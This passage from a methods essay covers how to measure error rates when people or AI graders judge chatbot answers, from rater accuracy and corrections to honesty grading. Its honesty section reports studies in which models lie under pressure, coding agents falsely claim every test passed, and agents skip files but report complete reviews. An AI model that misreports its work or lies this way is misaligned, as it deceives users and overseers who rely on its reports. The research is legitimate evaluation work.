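The calculation starts with provisional labels, such as the majority's, and estimates each rater's sensitivity and specificity against them. It then recalculates the probability that each case is a real error, giving more weight to the raters who seem more accurate, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. In Forster and colleagues' study, one physician had an estimated sensitivity of 0.83 and a specificity of 0.94, so a flag from this physician multiplies the odds of an adverse event by about 14. Another had an estimated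 sensitivity of 0.71 and a specificity of 0.50, so a flag from them multiplies the odds by only 1.4.

The model's rate is higher than the majority's because the average physician missed about a third of the events but flagged less than a fifth of the other cases. A real event would therefore get about 19 flags out of 30, and any other case would get about five. The model's threshold is 12 flags, while a majority requires 16.

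Some of the model's high probabilities are hard to believe. A version that treats all the physicians as equally accurate gives a case flagged by 14 of the 30 physicians a probability above 99% of being an adverse event, even though the other 16 disagreed. That figure depends on the assumptions that each case either is or isn't an adverse event and that the physicians' mistakes are independent. If the 14 physicians share a broad idea of what medical care can cause, their flags are closer to one opinion than to 14 pieces of evidence. If most raters share a mistake, like the outdated earthquake toll, the model would also count it as correct.

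The model also needs at least three raters. Two raters' yes-or-no grades provide only three independent numbers, but the model has to estimate five: the true rate and each rater's sensitivity and specificity. Organisers could add each item's difficulty to the model, but *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (2020) warns that such models have many more parameters and are difficult to fit to small datasets.

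### More raters or more answers

A second grade for one answer takes time that a rater could have spent on another answer. If the goal is a single error rate, more answers are usually the better purchase. The squared standard error of the rate is:

(variance between answers + variance within answers / K) / N

N is the number of answers and K is the number of raters per answer. Based on the earlier HealthBench estimates, the standard error for a total of 1,000 grades is 1.3 points with one physician per case, 1.8 with three and 2.1 with five.

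Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion about rankings in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*. They used professional translators' grades of machine translations to simulate thousands of small studies, and checked how often repeating a study would preserve every significant difference between systems. Grading each translation once gave more stable rankings than grading half as many translations twice.

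Other researchers recommend the opposite. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, found that 1,000 grades or fewer could reliably separate two simulated models on at least one measure in every dataset they tried, but this almost always took more than ten raters per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found benefits from as many as 100 raters per item. These papers mostly concern judgments such as whether a comment is toxic, and several of their measures compare a model's output with the whole spread of human opinion, which ten raters show far better than two. Extra raters help less, or not at all, when a measure uses only the majority's label.

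A study of factual errors rarely needs ten raters per answer, but if every answer is graded only once, the team can't estimate how often raters disagree. With 1,000 grades, a team could cover 800 answers by having three raters grade a random 100 of them and one rater grade each of the rest.

### How missed errors and false flags change the rate

The observed error rate combines the real errors that raters catch with the good answers that they wrongly flag:

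observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose two teams grade the same 1,000 answers, 300 of which contain a significant error.

| | Lenient team | Strict team |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Specificity | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| Real errors flagged, out of 300 | 180 | 285 |
| Good answers flagged, out of 700 | 21 | 175 |
| Reported error rate | 20% | 46% |

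Each team could defend its grading, because about 90% of the lenient team's flags are correct and the strict team misses hardly any errors. But neither team reports the true error rate of 30%.

Missed errors and false flags cancel out at only one true error rate, (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity), which is 7% for the lenient team and 83% for the strict one. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the raw rate is too high when the true rate is below this point and too low when it is above. Their paper is about automated graders, but the same arithmetic applies to people.

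False flags matter more as AI systems improve. If 1% of claims are false, and raters flag 90% of those and 2% of the true claims, they will report an error rate of 2.9%, nearly three times the true rate. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) reports that when the true rate is 0.1%, a false-flag rate of 0.1% makes about half of all flags wrong.

### Correcting the rate

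If organisers know their raters' sensitivity and specificity, they can run the formula backwards. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, gave this correction for medical screening, where the share of positive tests is a poor estimate of how common a disease is:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the lenient team, this is (0.201 + 0.97 − 1) / 0.57, or 30%. For the strict team, it is (0.46 + 0.75 − 1) / 0.70, also 30%.

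Organisers have to estimate sensitivity and specificity from answers whose correct grades they know, for example because they planted the errors. If they have few such answers, the correction can be nearly useless. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues give an example from HIV testing in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*. Of 225 pregnant women, 12 (5.3%) tested positive. An earlier study had used the same test on 221 women with HIV and 32 without, and one of the 32 had tested positive. The corrected rate is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points.

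That one false positive changes the corrected rate a lot. The rate would have been 5.7% if none of the 32 women had tested positive, and −1% if two had. Edwards and colleagues point out that an impossible result at least shows that the assumed sensitivity and specificity don't fit the data.

The two teams' corrected rates would also be imprecise. Suppose the organisers estimate each team's grading accuracy from 50 answers with a known error and 50 without. The strict team's raw rate of 46% has a margin of error of about 3 points, but its corrected rate of 30% has a margin of 13 points. The lenient team's corrected rate has a margin of 10 points. With 500 known answers of each kind, the margins on the corrected rates shrink to about 6 points for the strict team and 5 for the lenient team.

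Most of the strict team's uncertainty comes from estimating its specificity, so the organisers should give it more error-free answers. Lee and colleagues suggest choosing the split between error-free answers and answers with errors by running a pilot with about ten of each. For the strict team, roughly 80 error-free answers and 20 with errors would reduce the margin of error from 13 points to 11.

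The correction also becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to only slightly more than 1, because the denominator is close to zero. When they add up to exactly 1, raters are equally likely to flag a good answer and a bad one, so their flags carry no information about the true rate.

Larger samples won't help if the known answers are unlike the ones in the study. Raters who catch 95% of wrong dates may catch only half of the misleading omissions, in which case a correction based on dates would leave the estimated error rate too low. If a team flags none of 1,000 answers but is known to catch 20% of errors, that would suggest a true error rate below about 1.5%. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of automated graders, therefore goes slightly too far in arguing that no correction can recover the true rate from a grader that raises no flags. But the organisers would need independent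 human grades to know the 20% figure, and it would have to hold for the kinds of error in the study.

For severity judgments, the known grades are rulings by the codebook's authors, so the corrected rate estimates only what those authors would have reported if they had graded everything.

### Checking only the flagged answers

Many organisers try to improve their grades by having someone review every flagged error. This removes false flags but doesn't catch missed errors. Suppose 400 of 1,000 answers contain a significant error, and the raters have a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.90. They flag 340 of the 400 bad answers and 60 of the 600 good ones. Their reported rate of 40% is correct because the 60 false flags offset the 60 missed errors.

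An editor then reviews the 400 flagged answers and removes 48 of the 60 false flags. These corrections are right and make the list of errors more reliable, but the reported rate falls to 35% because the 60 missed errors are still not counted. The broadcasters' project teams checked "significant" grades this way, so their rates may be too low by their own standard.

When errors are rare, the same check can help a lot. If only 3% of the answers contained an error, these raters would report 12%, and removing four fifths of the false flags would lower the reported rate to 4.5%.

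In *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios* (Hogan, Zipfel and colleagues, 2015), 67 doctors reviewed 3,400 deaths in English hospitals and judged that 3.6% were probably avoidable. They discussed every death that seemed at all avoidable with an expert reviewer. This check could catch deaths wrongly judged avoidable, but not avoidable deaths that the doctors had overlooked. About 3,060 deaths ended up with no sign of avoidability. If the doctors had overlooked an avoidable death in just 1% of those, the rate would have been 4.5%. Some oversights are likely, because kappa was only 0.45 on the 486 cases that two doctors reviewed, even with a day's training and written guidance.

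Medicine has long had this problem because, as Walter notes in *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity*, doctors usually confirm a diagnosis only in people with a positive test. The simplest remedy is to also check a random sample of negative results. In the example with 400 answers flagged as bad, the editor could regrade a random 100 of the 600 unflagged answers and would expect to find about ten errors. That rate implies about 60 errors among all 600, which would raise the overall error rate from 35% to 41%, with a margin of about 3.5 points.

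Comparing two independent raters is another way to estimate missed errors. Suppose an editor confirms 40 errors that Ana flagged and 40 that Ben flagged, of which 32 are the same. Ben found 80% of the errors Ana found, so he probably found about 80% of all the errors, which puts the total at about 50. Together they found 48, so they probably both missed about two. This estimate is too low if some errors are hard for everyone to spot.

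### Grades that aren't independent

Treating the 23 teams as a sample of newsrooms widened the margin of error for the EBU's 45% from about 2 points to 5. Organisers can estimate this effect in advance by multiplying the usual standard error, which is about 1.0 point for 2,709 answers, by:

√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the average number of answers per team, about 118, and ρ is the correlation between grades from the same team. If ρ is 0.05, the multiplier is 2.6 and the standard error grows to 2.5 points. The 2,709 grades then give about as much precision as 400 independent ones. This ρ is plausible because the spread between the broadcasters' rates suggests about 0.04.

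Doubling the number of answers each team graded would reduce the standard error only from 2.5 to 2.4 points, while doubling the number of teams would reduce it to 1.8. The 30 questions also form clusters, because all the teams used them and some were much harder than others. Generalising to other news questions therefore requires an even wider margin of error.

Grades from the same rater form clusters too. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) compared a simulated model with a slightly worse one, using 123 people's ratings of 350 chatbot conversations. With 5,000 grades, the p-value (roughly the probability of seeing such a difference if the models were equally good) was 0.019 when they ignored who gave each grade and 0.045 when they kept each person's grades together. In a second dataset, groups of people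 rated social media comments in batches of 20. Accounting for the batches raised the number of grades needed for a significant result from 500 to 2,500 on some measures, including accuracy.

An error rate can be based on clustered grades and also depend on an uncertain correction. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) accounts for both in an analysis of how often reviewers of the same scientific paper make similar points. It bootstraps whole papers, and in each round it also draws new values for the classifier's sensitivity and specificity before calculating the corrected rate. A news study could similarly bootstrap whole newsrooms and draw new accuracy values for their raters in each round.

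### When a ranking survives

Raters can rank AI systems correctly even when every error rate they report is wrong. If the same raters grade two systems with the same sensitivity and specificity, the observed gap in error rates is the true gap multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). Suppose one assistant's true error rate is 30% and another's is 20%. The lenient team would report 20% and 14%, and the strict team 46% and 39%. Both teams rank the assistants correctly, but they report a smaller gap, which is harder to detect.

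If the lenient team grades only the worse assistant and the strict team grades only the better one, the worse assistant's rate is 20% and the better one's is 39%, which reverses their ranking. Riley and colleagues therefore recommend having the same rater grade every system's output for a given input, and dividing the work equally among raters.

With that arrangement, raters can disagree about many single items and still rank the systems alike. Riley and colleagues measured how closely the rankings agreed with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. For translations into Chinese, the average tau between two raters was 0.29 on single documents but 0.85 over all the documents they shared. For German, it rose from 0.40 to 0.69. The translators differed in how harshly they graded and could disagree about whether an error was minor or major, but much of this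 cancelled out.

Rater error doesn't cancel out of a comparison when raters treat the systems differently. Suppose raters recognise one assistant by its short, careful answers and trust it. They flag 70% of its real errors and 5% of its good answers. They distrust a chattier assistant and flag 90% of its errors and 15% of its good answers. If the true error rates are 25% for the trusted assistant and 20% for the other, the raters will report error rates of about 21% and 30%, which reverses the ranking. Grading more answers would make this ranking look more certain without correcting it.

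*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case with automated graders. On a set of biology questions, the AI model Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. One grader was much worse at judging Gemma's answers, and its raw grades put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same sensitivity and specificity put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. Correcting each model's score separately gave an interval more than 100 points wide. A method that relies more on the human labels when the grader is poor correctly put Gemma ahead, but overstated its lead at about 15 points.

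Organisers should therefore estimate sensitivity and specificity separately for each system before they correct a comparison. If they can't, they can work out how large an error it would take to change the ranking. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) supposes that each system's rate could be off by five points, so a gap between two systems could be off by ten. Of three gaps in the paper (about 2, 7 and 17 points), only the largest was certain to leave the same system ahead.

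By the same test, Gemini's last place for sourcing in the broadcasters' study is reliable, but the ranking by significant inaccuracies is not, because only six points separate first from last. Hiding the assistants' names helps only if raters can't recognise each assistant's style. Organisers can check this by asking raters to guess which assistant wrote each answer. If the guesses are often right, organisers can compare the grades that correct and incorrect guessers gave to the same answers.

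## Grading honesty as well as accuracy

An assistant that wrongly says the council closed the Lindhaven bridge may have the fact wrong, or it may name the transport authority when asked directly but blame the council when a user wants campaign material. The sentence is the same in both cases and a rater sees only text, so a journalist with the closure notice can mark the error but can't tell which kind it is. A statement is accurate if it matches the world, whereas its honesty depends on whether it matches what the model holds to be true, or the confidence the model conveys.

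A codebook for honesty can ask raters to look for four different things.

| What raters look for | Example | What they need besides the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A false statement | "The council ordered the closure." | The closure notice |
| A statement that contradicts the model's own answer elsewhere | The assistant blames the council in a leaflet but names the authority when asked directly | The model's answer to a neutral question |
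| A misleading impression made from true statements | "The council discussed the bridge on 3 March. It closed the next day." | The missing facts, and a rule about which reader to imagine |
| Confidence the evidence doesn't support | "The bridge will definitely reopen in autumn." | The engineers' estimate |

These faults don't always occur together. A model that consistently names the council is wrong but doesn't contradict itself. If it then names the authority to please a user, that answer is correct but contradicts its usual one.

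### Asking the same model twice

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests for contradictions between a model's answers. It defines lying as stating something one believes to be false, intending someone to accept it as true. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a checkable proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%.

The researchers first give the model a "pressure prompt", a task such as writing a press statement in which a false claim would be useful. They then ask about the proposition neutrally three times, and add two related questions if the answer is yes or no. Consistent neutral answers count as the model's belief. An automated grader records which answer, if any, each text contains. A program then compares the statement with the belief and labels any mismatch a lie. Evasive statements and inconsistent beliefs get separate labels and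 don't count as lies.

This replaces the hard question of whether an answer is dishonest with the easier question of what it asserts. It also measures honesty separately from accuracy. Among models available in early 2025, Grok 2 was accurate on 72.5% of the examples and lied on 63.0%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet was accurate on 82.2% and lied on 26.6%. A very small Llama model had the lowest lying rate, 13.1%, but was accurate on only 23.0%. Small models more often lack a consistent belief, and by this definition a model without one can't lie.

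To check the automated grader, people labelled each of its steps by hand on 150 examples. Their verdicts matched the grader's 86.4% of the time, without correction for chance. If all the mismatches went in one direction, a published lying rate could be off by almost 14 points. Ren and colleagues also asked GPT-4o, without the pressure, whether its earlier statement had been true. Its replies matched the grader's label in 83.6% of the cases marked as clearly honest or clearly a lie. But this check isn't independent, because the confession and the "belief" are both answers that the same model gives without pressure to say something false.

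MASK builds the intent to mislead into its prompts and doesn't check each answer for it. The researchers explain in a post announcing *The MASK Benchmark* that it also counts lies of omission as evasion rather than deception, even though they can still manipulate what a user believes.

Asking a model what it believes can also change the behaviour under study. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) had five models rate the credibility of false notices before deciding whether to act on them. When the researchers dropped the rating step, the rate of harmful actions rose by 15 percentage points on average. Organisers should therefore ask for the belief in a separate conversation.

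### Checking statements against records

An AI agent, which carries out tasks with tools, leaves a log that raters can compare with its own account of the work. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review sets of files and used the logs to see which files each had opened. In 774 of 1,140 runs, the agent skipped at least one file. An automated grader sorted the final reports from those runs. In 152 the agent admitted the gap, in 213 it didn't mention it, and in 409 it falsely claimed a complete review. The researchers call the last two groups misleading, and together they make up 80.4% of the 774 runs.

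How a codebook defines dishonesty can reverse the ranking of two models. Claude Opus 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 59% of its incomplete runs, and Grok 4.6 did so in only 10%. But Grok failed to mention the gap in another 66%, which Opus never did. Grok therefore looks far more honest than Opus if the codebook counts only false statements, but less honest if it counts all misleading impressions (76% to 59%).

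*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes claims that the records contradict from claims that go further than the records support. If an agent reports "all tests pass" after a test failed, the records contradict the claim. If it ran only half the tests and those passed, the claim goes further than the records support, though it may be true. The researchers found at least one claim of either kind in 37% of 435 work reports.

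True statements can still leave a misleading impression. To measure this, *DECOR* (Cai, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) lists the facts a model was given and weights each from 1 to 3 by importance. An automated grader then gives each fact four scores from 0 to 1, for how far the response omits it, distorts it, steers away from it or makes it vague. The four scores are averaged for each fact, and the average across facts, weighted by importance, is the response's deception index. The list makes omissions visible, but averaging can hide a serious one. Suppose a response handles four facts of weight 2 faithfully and leaves out the one fact of weight 3. If the grader scores the missing fact 1 for omission and 0 on the other three measures, its average is 0.25 and the index is 3 × 0.25 / 11, or about 0.07 out of 1.

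Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, can be measured with accuracy grades alone. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, 2025) asked models questions with and without a false belief attached, such as "I think the answer is London" after a question about the capital of France. Graders only had to decide whether each answer was right. When the false belief was attached, models trained to sound warm had error rates 11 percentage points higher than the original versions. The design can't show that any particular answer was sycophantic, because the model might have made the same mistake without the false belief.

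### How well people agree on deception and sycophancy

Other studies had people apply the labels directly. Raters mostly agreed on whether an answer was sycophantic, but much less on how sycophantic it was or in what way. In *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), three authors agreed closely on whether a model had given in to the user, but not on how its reasoning had drifted. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports moderate agreement on whether responses were sycophantic, but a mean kappa of only 0.21 on a five-point scale. An earlier version of the paper reported a kappa of 0.71, based on three of the five raters.

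The three trained raters in *FIGS* (2026) chose the same point on a four-point sycophancy scale little more than half the time. They were within one point of each other 91.9% of the time, but this is weaker agreement than it seems, because two people choosing at random would be within one point 62.5% of the time.

Splitting a label into parts can show where a codebook is weak. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026), raters judged separately whether the user had given a cue, whether the model had shifted towards it, and whether the answer was worse as a result. Alpha was 0.46 for the cue, 0.64 for the shift and 0.72 for the worse answer. The definition of a cue therefore needs the most work, although it looks like the easiest part.

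Labels that depend on intent or awareness don't always produce low agreement. In *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026), raters decided whether a model had recognised that a programming task was impossible but still gave a misleading final answer. In *Four Bridges* (2026), they sorted an agent's behaviour in a game into types of deception. In *Lies We Can See* (2026), raters reached a kappa of 0.79 when inferring an impostor's intent from game logs, though players cast as impostors are expected to deceive.

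Leaving intent out doesn't guarantee high agreement either. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026), annotators only had to mark whether a piece of information was explicit, implicit or absent in a report, and kappa was 0.57. Whether information is implicit depends on how much a reader can be expected to work out.

| Study | What people labelled | Raters | Items | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
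| *Talked Out of the Truth* | Whether an answer is sycophantic | 3 | 200 | κ = 0.87 |
| *Talked Out of the Truth* | How the reasoning drifted | 3 | about 60 | κ = 0.35 to 0.46 |
| *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* | Sycophantic, not sycophantic or indeterminate | 3 | 48 | α = 0.67 |
| *The Granularity Gap* | Sycophancy from 1 to 5 | 5 | 73 | κ = 0.21 |
| Cai and colleagues | Whether a response is deceptive | 2 | 600 | κ = 0.84 |
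| *SWE-DeceptionBench* | Active deception; passive deception | 2 | 50; 50 | 92%; 90% |
| *Four Bridges* | Type of deception | 3 | 24 | α = 0.71 |
| Yang and colleagues | Eleven types of unfaithful claim | 2 | 339 | mean κ = 0.76 |
| *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* | Information explicit, implicit or absent | 3 | 20 | κ = 0.57 |

Several of these samples are so small that the true agreement could be much higher or lower. Some of the raters were also authors, which probably raised agreement. Yang and colleagues' two coders only had to classify faults, because agents had already admitted that the 339 claims were wrong or unsupported. For the 37% figure, one author labelled the reports and another verified the labels, so there is no independent agreement to report. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of numbers in AI-written papers, describes this as a general gap. To its authors' knowledge,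 no earlier study had checked verdicts on agents' integrity against blinded human labels for each claim.

### From 0.498 to 1.0

Expressed confidence looks easier to code than deception because it appears in the wording. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested this by asking five models 142 factual questions, both in full and with a key detail missing. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became one about the tribe of "this chief". These questions and some tests of other behaviour produced 5,620 responses. Two authors each graded about half, and both graded a shared sample of 600.

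The raters reached a kappa of 0.853 on the 120 shared responses with a correctness grade. The codebook had three levels for uncertainty: "hedged" for phrases such as "I think" or "might", "assertive" for words such as "definitely", and "qualified" for words such as "likely" and for plain statements. The raters first reached a kappa of 0.498 for uncertainty on 359 shared responses. They then re-read the definitions and re-scored the uncertainty column once, as their protocol allowed, and kappa rose to 1.0.

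About 17% of the final labels for factual answers are "hedged", and nearly all the rest are "qualified". If the first-pass grades had a similar split, a kappa of 0.498 means the raters disagreed on roughly 50 of the 359 responses. After one re-reading, they agreed on all 359. Two independent raters who agree on 99% of such responses would have less than a 3% chance of doing so.

One innocent explanation is that both raters began to apply a mechanical rule, such as treating every "might" as a hedge. Another is that they discussed the cases or saw each other's grades. No record of adjudication exists, so readers can't tell which happened. Either way, the written definitions were the same in both rounds, and only the raters' use of them changed. The 1.0 shows that these two people ended with identical labels. The 0.498 is the better guide to how a new rater would do, just as grades from before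 a discussion are.

Sadi and colleagues used one rater's labels for the shared sample and report that the other rater's labels lead to the same conclusions. The conclusions about uncertainty have to match, because the two raters' final labels for it are identical. Recalculating the results with each rater's first-round labels would test whether the choice of rater matters.

The categories also affect the main finding, that 75.3% of wrong answers carried no hedge (73.2% were "qualified" and 2.1% "assertive"). A plain false statement probably sounds confident to most readers, but the "qualified" category also includes answers with "likely" in them, so "not coded as hedged" is a safer description than "confident".

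Comparing how often models hedge their right and wrong answers is a better way to judge whether hedging is a useful warning. The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their correct ones, so a hedge is weak evidence of an error. This comparison requires separate grades for wording and correctness, and it describes a model's answers as a group, since a single unhedged error could be bad luck.

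The high kappa for correctness hid a mistake that both raters made. Under the codebook, a reply that only asked for the missing detail was an abstention, but the raters had usually marked such replies incorrect. In the shared sample, both did so all 19 times. Sadi and colleagues found this before their final analysis and changed 247 labels. Those 247, plus four responses that were cut off, account for every abstention in the final data, so the raters had apparently never used the category. If the requests for clarification had been counted as errors, the error rate on incomplete questions would have been up to 68% instead of 52%.

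### Should the codebook mention intent?

Cai and colleagues would leave intent out. They argue that nobody can yet tell from a model's text alone whether it knowingly chose to deceive, and that knowing this wouldn't show how it misled the reader. Smyth and colleagues' definition also "requires no inference about intent". With rules like these, raters who disagree can check the log or the list of facts.

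The argument for including intent is that lying and error have different causes and need different remedies. Better search may correct a model's factual errors, but it won't fix a model that answers a neutral question correctly and then gives a false answer under pressure. Without a test of what a model holds to be true, more knowledgeable models will also tend to look more honest. MASK was built to avoid this confusion.

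Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Deceptive*, defined deception differently for human raters and for their automated grader. Twenty-two students labeled 231 responses, with instructions to call a response deceptive if it left a misleading impression and not to infer intent. The automated grader required evidence of a deliberate attempt to mislead, and its rules excluded honest mistakes, accidental contradictions and deceptive plans that the model had dropped.

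The two sets of labels still matched fairly well. The grader's F1 score for deceptive responses was 0.916, although labelling everything deceptive would have scored about 0.81, because the students found deception in roughly two thirds of the responses. The published figures imply a kappa of about 0.75. The labels probably matched partly because both the students and the grader could read the model's written reasoning, which sometimes includes an explicit plan to mislead. A journalist grading a chatbot's answer usually can't see this reasoning, and it doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer.

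If a codebook doesn't ask raters to judge intent, the study can report how often answers are false or misleading, which is what matters to a voter about to miss a deadline, but it can't support the headline "AI lies". Asking raters to judge intent from the answer alone doesn't support that headline either, because the resulting rate partly measures how suspicious the raters are.

It is better to grade the misleading content first and record any evidence of what the model held to be true in a separate column. Suppose 30 of 100 answers mislead, and in 12 of those cases the model answers a neutral question correctly. The organisers can report that 30% of the answers mislead and that 12% contradict the model's answer to the neutral question. The other 18 may be errors, or deception that the neutral question failed to expose. Even the 12 don't prove intent, since other things, such as a change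 of wording, may also make a model's answers inconsistent. Repeating the neutral question in the style of the original request, but without the incentive to mislead, would test whether the wording was responsible.

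## Automated graders and the errors a rubric does not foresee

The four chatbots in NewsBench produced about 12,500 answers containing roughly 190,000 claims. At five minutes per claim, human fact-checkers would need about 16,000 hours to check them all. Wilde and colleagues instead had experts label a few hundred claims, used those labels to tune and test a model, and let the model grade the rest. Most of the honesty studies also relied on automated graders. In such studies, the expert labels are usually the main evidence that the model's grades can be trusted.

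### From codebook to prompt

The organisers first turn the codebook into written instructions for the model. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots on facts on which published sources disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910. Their grader receives the question, the chatbot's response and a key with both accepted answers. It must work out exactly what the question asks for, check whether the response covers each accepted answer, and look for material contradictions before giving full, partial or no credit. The instructions also list what not to penalise, such as reasonable rounding. Human raters could use the same rules almost unchanged.

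The organisers then tune the instructions on answers that experts have already labelled. For factual claims, Wilde and colleagues used about 200. They compared the model's grades with the experts', had an AI coding agent propose changes to the instructions where the two disagreed, and repeated this until the results stopped improving.

Instructions revised this way will partly fit the quirks of those 200 claims, so the final test needs new claims. Wilde and colleagues used about 300, each labelled by at least two experts.

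### Why a perfect grader can fail the test

The test measures how well the model matches the experts, who also make mistakes. Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers contain a significant error, and an expert flags 80% of those and 5% of the others. A perfect grader would agree with her on 920 answers, for a kappa of 0.75. A second expert who is just as accurate, but whose mistakes are independent of hers, would agree with her on 860, for a kappa of 0.56.

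An automated grader whose agreement with the first expert is 0.56 may be as accurate as the second expert. A grader that reaches 0.75 may be flawless, or it may be less accurate and share many of the first expert's mistakes. A grader that made all of her mistakes and no others would score 1, higher than a flawless grader.

Adjudicated labels are a better standard than one expert's grades because they correct some individual mistakes, but they keep the mistakes that the experts share.

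### Results by task

Published tests of automated graders often report macro F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for each grade. With two grades, such as "true" and "false", and a grader that uses them in the same proportions as the experts, it has a simple relationship to kappa:

macro F1 = (1 + κ) / 2

A macro F1 of 0.69 therefore corresponds to a kappa of about 0.4, and a grader that does no better than chance has a macro F1 of 0.5. The table uses this formula to convert the NewsBench and HealthBench results, so those figures are approximate.

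| What was graded | Agreement between people | Grader's agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Short factual answers, with a key | not reported | 0.82 to 0.88 |
| NewsBench: whether a state controls an outlet | 0.69 | about 0.9 |
| NewsBench: whether an answer is neutral | 0.72 | about 0.7 |
| NewsBench: whether a claim is true | 0.39 | about 0.4 |
| HealthBench: whether a response meets a criterion | about 0.4 | about 0.4 |
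| Public health: all four criteria | 0.56 | 0.42 and 0.55 |
| Public health: completeness | 0.76 | 0.59 and 0.57 |
| Public health: factual consistency | 0.46 | 0.06 and 0.17 |

Automated graders do best when they have an answer key. Pan and colleagues compared their grader, GPT-5.6-Sol, with three graduate students on responses from four models. The grader and the students gave the same grade 90% to 93% of the time and ranked the models in the same order. The grader was slightly more lenient, giving full credit more often than the students did for all four models, by 1.4 percentage points on average. The largest gap, two points, was for GPT-5.6-Sol's own responses, but differences this small could be due to chance.

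HealthBench has no answer key for most of its questions. Borgohain and Mariathas report that OpenAI's grader, GPT-4.1, reached a macro F1 of 0.709 against physicians. It agreed with them 55% to 75% of the time, the same range as physicians agreed with one another. This supports using GPT-4.1 in place of one more physician, but matching physicians is a modest achievement because they split on more than a fifth of the cases.

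An overall agreement figure can also hide a criterion on which the grader fails. For *Healthier LLMs* (Feldman, Harris and colleagues, 2026), two experts and an automated grader checked 100 AI answers against British public health guidance. Across all four criteria, the grader agreed with the second expert (0.55) about as well as the experts agreed with each other (0.56). On factual consistency, meaning whether the answer gets the facts and the intended meaning of the guidance right, the grader's agreement with both experts was close to chance.

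Rare errors can lower kappa, but they can't explain this gap, because the two experts reached 0.46 on the same answers. Feldman and colleagues based their later analysis on completeness and on faithfulness, meaning whether an answer adds anything that isn't in the guidance. That was sensible. A reader who saw only the overall figure might have trusted the grader on facts too.

A model approved to grade answers written by people may need another test before it grades answers written by AI systems. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, formally tests whether a model can replace a human grader. With an expert's grades as the reference, GPT-5.4-mini passed on solutions written by people but failed on solutions written by AI systems. The result is tentative because there were only five human reviewers.

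### When the grader corrects the experts

The published averages for NewsBench's factuality grader imply that it flagged about 77% of the claims that experts labelled false and about 27% of those they labelled true. Roughly half of its flags were therefore wrong by the experts' labels.

The senior fact-checker's review found 60% of such disputed flags correct or defensible, which makes the grader look much better. Including the flags that the experts had agreed with, Wilde and colleagues conclude that about 85% of the grader's flags were correct or defensible.

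The experts clearly missed some real errors. The grader loses points in the test when it catches one of these errors, so its macro F1 of 0.69 partly reflects the experts' mistakes.

But the review doesn't show that the grader is better than the experts. A "defensible" flag can still violate the codebook, which tells raters to mark ambiguous claims as true. The review also covered only claims that the grader had flagged and the experts had passed, so it could only improve the grader's record. A fairer review would also include claims that only the experts flagged and a random sample of claims on which both agreed, and it would hide from the fact-checker who gave each grade.

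The test results also can't be used to correct the published error rates, because putting the test's sensitivity and specificity into the correction formula would give a negative error rate for all four chatbots. If the grader flagged 27% of true claims in ordinary answers, it would report at least a quarter of all claims as false for every chatbot, but it reported between 0.85% and 4.3%. This is most likely because the test claims were much harder than ordinary ones. Wilde and colleagues deliberately included a large share of unsupported claims, and the true claims that ended up in the test may have been unusually doubtful.

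### Does a model repeat its own grades?

A model can grade the same answer many times without remembering its earlier grades, so stability is much easier to test in a model than in a physician. Haldar and Hockenmaier had three open-weight models each judge three times whether news summaries were consistent with the original articles. Krippendorff's alpha across each model's three runs was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen 3.

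These models are now old, but newer graders also give the same answer different scores when they grade it again. For *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions that call for a list, GPT-OSS-120B graded 9,045 answers from each of three Claude models five times. Between 86% and 90% of the answers got the same score every time. The average score for each Claude model varied by no more than 0.0017 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the changes in individual scores largely cancelled out. A stable average is enough to rank models, but not to tell a user whether a particular answer is wrong.

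A model's grades vary between runs because it normally chooses each word partly at random. Organisers can switch this randomness off, which makes a grader more repeatable but not more accurate. In Haldar and Hockenmaier's tests, switching it off lowered the average of sensitivity and specificity by 0.2 to 0.7 points for all three models, while taking a majority vote over three runs raised that average by 1.2 to 2.5 points. With the randomness off, Llama 3.1 averaged 58.4%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

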